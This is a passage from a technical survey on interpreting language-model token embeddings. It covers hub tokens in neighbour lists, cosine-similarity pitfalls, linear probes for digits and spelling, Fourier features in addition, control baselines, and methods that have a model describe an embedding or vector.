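Llama's top hub is a neighbour of about 59% of the vocabulary. Cosine similarity helps in every model but removes nearly all the hubs only in OLMo. The worst hubs are mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia, code punctuation in Llama and "madeupword0000" in OPT. OLMo's worst hubs include "remn", "glimp" and "supernat", which are word fragments like " newcom".

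The junk hubs appear only when an investigator compares tokens with each other. When the model predicts text, it instead compares its final vector with the output embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues found that the hubs in that comparison are common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't.

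Quemy found the same problem in the input tables of several current models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contains the nearest Euclidean neighbour of 99.7% of the other tokens, so the neighbour list for almost any token begins with a short row.

This can also distort conclusions about a whole embedding table. Earlier researchers had estimated how many dimensions the Pythia models' embeddings occupy from the distances between each token and its five nearest neighbours. Their estimates rose from 27 in the 160-million-parameter model to 122 in the 12-billion one. Quemy reproduced these numbers, then removed the shortest tenth of the rows and got estimates between 9.5 and 17 for all six sizes. Removing a random tenth instead, which Quemy did for four of the sizes, raised the estimates slightly, so the short rows had inflated the original figures.

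The hubs overlap with under-trained tokens but aren't the same set. Of 97 GPT-2 tokens confirmed as under-trained using Land and Bartolo's prompts, 50 had rows in the shortest tenth, about five times as many as we'd expect by chance. But in two Pythia models whose starting weights are available, the short rows had moved as far from their starting values as the rest, so most of them had received updates.

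In most of the models, scaling all the rows to the same length (equivalent to using cosine similarity) gave results close to those from removing the short rows. GLM-4.7 was an exception because it has 485 rows with almost no length, all pointing in the same direction. Scaling puts these rows at a single point, so they become all five neighbours of every token near it.

### Shared directions and word frequency

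Cosine similarity is high even between unrelated tokens if all embeddings share a large common part. Work reviewed in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) showed that embeddings spread out almost evenly around a centroid that is far from zero. Earlier, researchers had thought that embeddings were confined to a narrow cone.

The common part can make an opaque token look related to everything. Suppose that each ordinary token is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and its own perpendicular vector of length 1, while an opaque token has the same shared vector but only 0.2 of its own. The cosine similarities are:

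| Pair | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated ordinary tokens | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two related ordinary tokens | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| An ordinary token and the opaque one | 0.89 | 0 |

Before centring, the opaque token is closer to the ordinary token than the related token is, although it shares only the common vector with the ordinary token. This may be why glitch tokens appeared in so many of the lists for GPT-2, at least in the smallest model, where they are near the centroid.

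Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured how much the shared part matters. They trained small GPT-2-style models with ordinary Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, and with a version that uses the same scaling for every token in the embedding table to keep the centroid from drifting. They ran each setting three times and compared the cosine similarities of word pairs with human similarity ratings.

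For the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the centroid's length was 82% of the average embedding's length with ordinary Adam and 3% with the modified version. The 82% figure implies a typical cosine similarity of about $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$ between unrelated tokens. The correlation with human ratings was 0.57 with the modified version but only 0.05 with ordinary Adam, down from 0.15 after 5 billion tokens. Both models predicted text about equally well, so a model can learn the language even when the raw angles between its embeddings are almost unrelated to the meanings of words.

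Token frequency also affects the geometry of embeddings. In the same experiment, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding was −0.66 with ordinary Adam and 0.77 with the modified version. The choice of optimizer alone can therefore determine whether common tokens have short or long embeddings. Quemy found positive correlations in seven models but negative ones in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A neighbour list that mixes common and rare tokens may reflect embedding lengths more than meanings, especially if it uses Euclidean distance or dot products.

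The direction of a token's embedding also depends on how common the token is. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) ranks the directions in the output table by how strongly the embeddings vary along them. Common tokens depend most on the directions at the two ends of this ranking, and filtering out those directions improved models' embeddings of whole texts. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compares checkpoints of Pythia-410M and finds that the embeddings of rare tokens move more during training than those of common ones. The neighbours of a rare token may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

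### Can rescaling make cosine similarity arbitrary?

A deeper objection is that training may not determine the angles at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models that predict a user's choices from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by 3, all the dot products stay the same. The angles between items do not:

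| Version | First item | Second item | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| First coordinate multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| First coordinate divided by 3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, 0) | 0.32 |

All three versions make the same predictions. Steck and colleagues even describe a case where a suitable rescaling makes every item's similarity to every other item exactly zero. (*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) had made a related point about word vectors.)

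Whether this freedom exists depends on how developers train the model. If they penalise only the size of the product of the two tables, rescaling doesn't change the penalty. If they penalise each table separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change angles. But a unique solution isn't necessarily meaningful. Steck and colleagues proved their results only for linear models, but said they expected similar or larger problems in deep ones.

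*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity. Keeping every embedding at length 1 during training rules out the rescaled versions. Normalising afterwards doesn't help, because training has already settled on one of the possible scalings. This defence doesn't cover most language models, since their embeddings have different lengths. Gemma 4 comes closer, because its input embeddings all have the same length by design.

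In a transformer, the answer depends on the table. For the output table of an untied model, the freedom is real. With $z_j$ for the normalised coordinates of the final vector and $g_j$ for their learned weights, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_j g_j z_j u_{ij}$$

if we leave out the learned constant. Multiplying $g_1$ by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every output embedding by 3 changes no score, but it does change the cosine similarities.

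An investigator can avoid this problem by multiplying the weights into the table before centring it, because the product $g_j u_{ij}$ is the same in all the rescaled versions. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of step for the layers inside a model, where the weights can be merged into the next matrix.

The input table has much less freedom. Its rows go into the vector that every layer reads and updates, and normalisation divides that vector by its size, so stretching one coordinate would usually change the model's behaviour. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which rotations and reflections of this vector leave the behaviour unchanged. In most current models, these only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. If the learned normalisation weights are merged into the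 neighbouring matrices, all other rotations and reflections also leave the behaviour unchanged. None of these changes affects the angle between two embeddings. Tying the tables also removes the freedom on the output side, because any change to an output row would change what the first layer receives.

Even when the angles are fixed, cosine similarity may not reflect how the model uses the embeddings. It treats all directions equally, while the model's layers may ignore some and depend heavily on others. The model's predictions alone can't determine which measure to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the predictions stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the output embeddings, provided the final vectors change to match. One common choice is to whiten the table, which rescales it so that the embeddings vary equally in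 every direction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for splitting output embeddings into meaningful components gave incoherent results without whitening. This was judged by eye from a set of examples, but it suggests that the choice can matter a great deal.

### Checking a neighbour list

Most of these errors are easy to detect. An investigator can make the list with Euclidean distance, cosine similarity, and cosine similarity after centring, and compare the results. Hubs also make lists overlap, whereas two random lists of ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share a token only about once in 500 comparisons, so it is important to count how many other tokens have each neighbour in their lists. Nielsen and colleagues call a token a hub if it is in at least 100 lists of ten. An investigator can ignore such neighbours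 or apply a standard correction for hubness. Quemy recommends repeating the analysis without the shortest tenth of the rows.

A randomised table shows how much of a neighbour list comes from row lengths alone. To make one, the investigator centres the table, gives each row a random direction while keeping its length, and adds the centroid back. This removes any meaning in the directions, so if the opaque token still has the same neighbours, they are not evidence of what it means. Shuffling the values within each column is a weaker test, because it mixes long rows with short ones and so removes many of the hubs.

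Comparing separate training runs shows whether a neighbour depends on random starting values. The runs must share a vocabulary, as the Pythia models do. The investigator should compare neighbour lists instead of the vectors themselves, because coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to coordinate 203 with the opposite sign in another. When Sweeney tried to match coordinates between models from separate runs, only 0.5–3.1% of the coordinates had stable partners. Neighbour lists don't require this matching, since they depend only on distances or angles. Rerunning k-means from different random starts does not test the effect of training, since every run uses the same table of vectors.

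The final step is to check the interpretation. People are good at finding a theme in any ten words, so the investigator should also make lists for tokens with a similar frequency, length and script. A second person then sees the proposed meaning and five unlabelled lists, one of which belongs to the opaque token, and chooses the list that fits best. A guess would be right 20% of the time, so across ten opaque tokens the chance of guessing six or more correctly is below 1%. Rumbelow and Watkins needed only a simple version of this comparison to see that the neighbours of " newcom" were unremarkable.

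## Looking for number and spelling information with probes

An investigator reading a neighbour list has to guess what the tokens have in common, but can use a probe to test one specific guess, such as whether an embedding contains a number's last digit or a word's letters. Number tokens and ordinary words are good for trying out the method because the right answers are known.

### Training a probe

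A probe is a small model that predicts a property of a token from its embedding alone. The investigator labels a set of tokens with the property, trains the probe on most of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The language model itself doesn't change. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each possible label $r$ the score

$$w_r\cdot e + b_r$$

for an embedding $e$ and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts $w_r$ and $b_r$. A probe can also be a small neural network, which finds more complicated patterns but memorises more easily.

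A probe's accuracy on its training tokens means little. Llama-3-8B has single tokens for the numbers 0 to 999, and its embeddings have 4,096 components, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels for these tokens, even random ones. Only accuracy on tokens left out of training can show whether the probe found a rule.

Accuracy also depends on the number of labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $T$ equally common labels, it is

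$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

An accuracy of 55% gives a $\kappa$ of 10% for telling odd from even numbers, but 50% for naming the last digit.

A high score on new tokens shows that this kind of probe can predict the property from the embedding. The embedding may encode the property itself or only something correlated with it, and the language model may not use either. A low score may just mean that the probe was too simple or was trained on too few examples.

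### Period 10 and the last digit

Before training a probe on number tokens, an investigator can look for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform. It takes the embeddings $e(n)$ in numerical order and measures how well they match waves of different frequencies $\nu$:

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\|^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is how many numbers there are, and $P(\nu)$ is the power at frequency $\nu$. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has frequency 1/10.

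Suppose one component of the embedding of the number $n$ is $\cos(2\pi n/10)$. It is −0.31 for 7, 17, 27 and every other number ending in 7. With 1,000 numbers, this component has a power of 250 at frequency 1/10, while random values with the same variance would average 0.5 at every frequency. The cosine is also −0.31 for numbers ending in 3, but a second component, $\sin(2\pi n/10)$, is 0.95 for those and −0.95 for numbers ending in 7. Together, the two components place the ten possible last digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart.

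Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at four of these periods (2, 2.5, 5 and 10) in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL, and similar patterns in other models.

The result can depend on how many numbers the analysis includes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a period-2 spike in GPT-J with 360 numbers but not with 361. A Fourier transform of $N$ numbers only tests frequencies that are multiples of $1/N$, and when $N$ is odd, these don't include 1/2, the frequency of a period-2 pattern.

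### How models use the pattern to add

On a clock face, adding numbers means adding angles. With period 10, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The sum is 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which stands for 5, the last digit of 15. Because 15 and 25 share a position on this circle, the model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. They removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from what these parts contribute to the scores of the number tokens. Accuracy fell to:

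| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention parts | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward parts | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the clock idea. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

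This experiment changed the layers' outputs but not the embeddings. To test the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random starting weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it the pre-trained model's embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pre-trained embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition, but this test doesn't show whether it is the periodic part, because the model received the embeddings whole.

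Kantamneni and Tegmark isolated the pattern more precisely in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximated the model's internal vector for a number $a$ using nine values: $a$ itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the approximation for $a$, and measured how much the score of the answer for $a$ rose. In GPT-J, at the best layer, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the real vector. An approximation that kept the nine directions in which the vectors vary most gave 6.1, and one that used a polynomial in $a$ gave 3.1. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the nine values, the approximation had no useful effect. Removing the fitted directions from the vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

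The approximation worked much better after the first layer than on the raw embeddings, so that layer seems to produce part of the number representation. The approximation also misses some of the model's information about numbers. For multiplying by 1.5, the nine-value version scored 5.2, below the 6.7 from the nine most variable directions. In Llama, a similar approximation of the answer's vector worked less well than in the other two models, which suggests that Llama adds partly in another way.

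### When number frequencies produce the same pattern

Periodic embeddings can also appear without any arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, replaced each number's embedding with the number's frequency in a collection of text and applied the same transform. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

They also trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes on the numbers 0 to 999. All the sources in this table have the spikes:

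| Source of the vectors | $\kappa$, odd or even | $\kappa$, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (the usual design) | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | chance | chance |
| Number frequencies alone | chance | chance |

The LSTM even had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Fu and colleagues constructed an example that shows how an embedding can have this power without a linear probe being able to read the last digit. Let the embedding be one value, $5d + Bm$, where $d$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the digits before it. If $B = 0.03$, numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38 and numbers ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate them. If $B = 31$, then 7, 17 and 27 are at 35, 66 and 97, mixed in with numbers that have other endings, and the best linear probe is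 right only about 11% of the time. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average position of each group of numbers with the same last digit. When $B = 31$, the variation within the groups hides the last digit, as it did in the LSTM.

Fu and colleagues altered the transformer's training text to find out which features of it the transformer had learned from. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, the spikes remained but the probes did no better than chance. When they instead moved whole sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, $\kappa$ for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. So frequencies alone produce the spikes, but how well a probe can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which each number appears. The transformer trained on normal text later learned addition faster than the one trained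 on random numbers. This may not be because of the information the probes read, since random replacement also destroys other information, such as which numbers are large.

In eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, linear probes predicted a number's last digit with a $\kappa$ of at least 99%. In Llama-3-8B, the same method predicted the remainder after division by 7 no better than chance. The second result is a useful control because a probe that only memorised numbers would do equally well or badly on both tasks.

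Agreement between models is weaker evidence. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that different models have very similar number embeddings, but this could be partly because they all train on text with similar number frequencies.

### Recovering letters from embeddings

A model that receives "employee" as one token never sees its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether its embedding contains them anyway. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a small neural network to predict whether a token includes it, using equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter. As a control, they repeated the training with random vectors in place of the embeddings. They report F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores about 50 here and a perfect probe scores 100:

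| Embeddings | F1 | F1 with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe (older word vectors) | 67.6 | 49.6 |

Some of this could come from grammar. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, so a probe can often guess the "y" if the embedding shows that the token is an adverb. Kaushal and Mahowald also trained probes only on predicted parts of speech and types of name. These reached 61, so grammar helps but explains only a small part of GPT-J's score.

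Another possible source is the tokenizer, which can split the same word in different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" with a leading space but splits "dictionary" without one into "d" and "ictionary". A model that learns to treat these alike may also learn something about spelling. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text in which they split some words at random. Splitting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared less often.

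*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that they didn't control for token length. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and embeddings contain information about length. As a rough example, suppose each letter in a token has a 10% chance of being an "e". A three-letter token then contains one 27% of the time and a ten-letter token 65% of the time. If half the tokens have three letters and half have ten, guessing from length alone is right 69% of the time. Length could inflate all the scores, though it is unlikely to produce one as high as GPT-J's.

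It is also easier to tell which letters a token contains than what order they are in. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained probes to name the letter at a given position. Linear probes couldn't extract the letters at all, so the paper used nonlinear ones. It concludes that embeddings do not encode characters, even though the models can spell out single tokens. Both can be true because an embedding only has to identify its token for later layers to supply a memorised spelling, so a failed spelling probe doesn't mean that the model can't spell. Still, ordinary embeddings seem to lack some useful spelling information, since *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) improved models on standard benchmarks by adding it.

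### Held-out tokens and control labels

If "employ" is in the training set and "employed" is in the test set, a probe can succeed on "employed" by matching its embedding to the similar one for "employ" and reusing that answer. Kaushal and Mahowald prevented some of this by keeping all forms of a dictionary word on one side of the split. For fragments such as " practition", which have no dictionary form, an investigator can use the merge tree to keep related tokens together.

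To measure how much a probe can simply memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with random answers. The real task was to label words in sentences with their parts of speech. In the control task, they assigned each word one of the same 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

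| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network memorises random labels almost as well as it performs the real task, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. A much smaller network is almost as accurate and has less capacity to memorise.

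This control doesn't transfer directly to an embedding table. It works on sentences because most words in the test set also occur in the training set, so the probe can reuse the labels it memorised. In an embedding table each token appears only once, so the probe would always be tested on tokens it hasn't seen and would score at chance on their random labels, however easily it memorises.

A better control preserves the link between the labels and the suspected shortcut but otherwise randomises the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for probes on a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. The likely shortcut there is a state's position in the chain, so the control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For spelling, an investigator could shuffle the "contains e" labels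 among tokens of the same length. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use length but not the letters, so its score is a baseline for the probe trained on the real labels.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

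### Applying a probe to an opaque token

A probe outputs a prediction for any vector, including the randomly initialized embedding of a token the model never trained on. Even on ordinary tokens, a probe with high average accuracy can make mistakes on many of them. If a probe is right about each letter 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 letters right for only 20% of tokens.

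The string " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 11 different letters. To test whether its embedding encodes them, an investigator can run all 26 letter probes on it and count the correct answers. The investigator can then run the probes on tokens that the model never trained on and score the results against the same 11 letters. If the unused tokens do equally well, the probes are only predicting common letters. Rare tokens known to appear in the training data are another useful comparison, since a probe trained mostly on common tokens may work differently on rare ones. In GPT-J, Kaushal and Mahowald found letters slightly easier to recover from less frequent tokens, but we can't infer from this how probes behave on tokens the model never saw.

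### Comparison with untrained networks

An investigator using a probe has to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then test how well the description predicts where else the feature is active.

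Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

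A random network still gives a token the same embedding each time, and the later layers don't completely scramble it. A feature can therefore respond reliably to one word and get an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing. But Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. They claim only that high average scores don't show that the model learned the features, not that features from trained models are meaningless.

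Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72. Some of the partly random autoencoders still learned a good deal, since one version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. But the editing result shows that even tests that change the model's behaviour need a random baseline.

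The equivalent check for an embedding probe is to repeat the analysis on the model's starting weights, if the developers published them, as they did for Pythia. If a probe predicts a property equally well from those weights, the property did not come from training.

### When decodable information counts as used

A model can fail to use information that a probe recovers easily. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) finds that in cases where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. The reverse happened in the middle layers, where replacing the vectors changed the answer although probes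 could recover little about the count.

A probe's weights also don't reliably show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

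A model counts as using information in a vector if changing only that information changes the output in the predicted way. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough, because almost any damage to the vector can cause one. The evidence for numbers meets this standard in the models tested on addition, where removing slow waves caused errors in the size of the answer and removing fast ones caused errors in its last digit. This evidence is limited to addition in those models, and mostly to vectors that at least one layer has already processed. For spelling, Kaushal and Mahowald showed that letters can be decoded from the embeddings, but they did not test whether removing that information makes the model spell worse.

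## Asking a model to define a token or an embedding

A probe can test only for a property that the investigator has thought of and can label. Asking the model to define a token avoids this limit, because the model can answer in ordinary words. The investigator puts the token into a prompt such as "A typical definition of '…' would be" and reads the completion. The same prompt works for a vector that belongs to no token, such as an average of several embeddings or a random point.

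The answers are easy to read, but they are hard to check because a language model will complete the sentence fluently whatever is between the quotation marks, even if nothing is.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

To ask about a vector instead of a token, an investigator:

1. writes the prompt with a placeholder where the word would go,
2. looks up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens as usual,
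3. replaces the placeholder's embedding with the vector, and
4. lets the model generate text with the vector still in place.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used this method on vectors from inside a model. They ran Llama 2 70B on one text, copied a vector from one of its layers, and put it in place of the message in a second prompt, which asked the model to summarise that message.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, in which the investigator chooses the layer to copy from, the layer to insert into, the second prompt, and even a second model. In one example, the researchers copied the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers of Vicuna 13B. With vectors from the first two layers, the output described a country in the United Kingdom. With the vector from the fourth layer it described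 a royal title, and with the one from the sixth it described Diana herself. The early vectors contain little more than "Wales", and later layers add information from the words before it. A definition of a token's raw embedding can therefore differ from a definition of the same token a few layers later.

Part of any description comes from the words the model has already written. If a vector leads to "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contributed only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each token $t_i$ of the description by how much the vector $h$ raises its probability:

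$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the description so far. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 70% with the vector and 10% with the ordinary placeholder, while "tourist" has 35% and 33%. The scores are 0.60 and 0.02, so "Everest" comes mostly from the vector and "tourist" from the preceding words.

### How accurate the descriptions are

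Early tests were encouraging. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2 the vector for an object in a text game and asked which of two states the object was in. The model answered correctly 60–80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their method with linear probes on 12 tasks in GPT-J and found it clearly better on six. When the task was to name a company's chief executive from the vector for the company's name, their method scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%.

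That comparison favoured their method in two ways. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. They also inserted each vector into every layer and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer, while the probe had one attempt. Results in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the extra attempts help a lot. On six of the same tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 38% when any layer could supply the answer and about 10% with one fixed pair of layers.

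They also found a more basic problem. When Llama was given the original text and the question but no vector, it averaged 64%, the same as a version trained to read vectors. The tests therefore couldn't show that the descriptions contained anything beyond what a reader of the text would know.

To separate the two, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people, then had a second model, which hadn't been trained on those facts, describe the first one's vectors. The second model's accuracy was zero for every attribute. When they instead trained only the describing model on such facts, it answered correctly 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and attribute. Some of those answers would be right by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from the first model's vectors, because that model hadn't been trained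 on the facts.

Asking a model about its own token avoids the mismatch between two models. However, the model's description may still draw on anything it associates with the string, including facts unrelated to how it uses the token in other texts.

Training a small adapter to transform the vector before insertion can make the descriptions much better. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, collected vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics by giving Llama-3.1-8B prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracting the average vector. They checked whether a description of each vector matched its own topic better than any other. The basic SelfIE method succeeded for 1.3% of held-out topics, and adding the adapter raised this to 93.7% without changing the language model.

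One of the simpler adapters they tried is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector. In a comparison of adapters for describing sparse autoencoder features, adding $b$ accounted for about 85% of the total improvement in predicting the labels. Since $b$ is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular vector. It may help the model read the vectors, but it can also just teach the model what a typical label looks like. Inserting $b$ alone would show the adapter's default description. Adapters also transferred poorly, and those trained on autoencoder features identified at most 8.7% of the Wikipedia topics. Rows of the embedding table are different again, so an adapter needs testing on ordinary tokens before anyone uses it on an opaque one.

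Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead train a whole model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's vectors. In one test, the other model gave hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle identified the word from the vectors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles often invent details even after improvements to the training. An oracle got the secret word right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct.

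However, checking whether answers agree can't reveal a default answer that the model gives regardless of the vector. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions in this way. On one task this gave 50% accuracy, although the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still contained a good deal of information. A similar default seems to explain much of what was found in the best-known study of definitions for embeddings.

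### GPT-J's definitions of random vectors

In 2023, Watkins changed the embeddings of ordinary tokens to see whether GPT-J would get their first letters wrong. He used the definition prompt to check that the changes had not altered the word's meaning for the model. For " hatred", GPT-J first gave the definition "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". As he moved the embedding further along one direction, the definition became circular, then described a period of time, and finally described a person who belongs to a group. The definitions of other words went through similar stages, and moving embeddings in random directions had the same effect.

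Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, then took random vectors at 112 distances from the centroid, 100 at each distance, and asked GPT-J to define them. Almost all real tokens are about 1 from the centroid, but his distances went from 0.02 to 22,000. The definitions changed with distance:

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
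| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group", with variations |
| 1 | mostly group membership, with some about authority, states of being and abilities |
| 2–200 | also small, round, flat or sharp things, holes, animals, plants, clergy and royalty |
| Over 500 | mostly members of a group with "some common characteristic" |

Watkins tentatively described this as a crude ontology, a system of basic concepts arranged in layers around the centroid. He noted that the definitions rarely mentioned modern technology and that their references to members and non-members resembled set theory. He offered no explanation and asked readers for suggestions.

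### One cloud that looks like two shells

Watkins found that the embeddings of nearly all real tokens have a norm of about 2, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. They also lie in a thin shell of radius 1 around the centroid, which is 1.718 from the origin. His original picture showed the tokens as a ring where the two shells meet.

One cloud of points with its centre away from the origin produces both measurements. If $c$ is the centroid, each token is $c + r_i$, where $r_i$ is its offset from the centroid. Its squared norm is

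$$\|c + r_i\|^2 = \|c\|^2 + \|r_i\|^2 + 2\,c\cdot r_i$$

The offsets average to zero by definition, so the last term disappears from the average. The average squared norm is therefore about $1.718^2 + 1^2 = 3.95$, which gives a typical norm of 1.99. This calculation holds for any set of points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the offsets of individual tokens also tend to be nearly perpendicular to $c$, so almost every token has a norm close to this value.

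A reader, leogao, demonstrated the effect with 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution, using a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each coordinate:

| | GPT-J's tokens | Gaussian points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the origin to the centre | 1.718 | $3\sqrt{1000} \approx 94.9$ |
| Typical distance from a point to the centre | about 1 | $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ |
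| Typical norm predicted from these | 1.99 | 100 |
| Typical norm observed | about 2 | about 100 |

The Gaussian points don't come from training, yet they show the same two shells. Measuring from a third point would give another shell. Watkins accepted this and added a note to the post.

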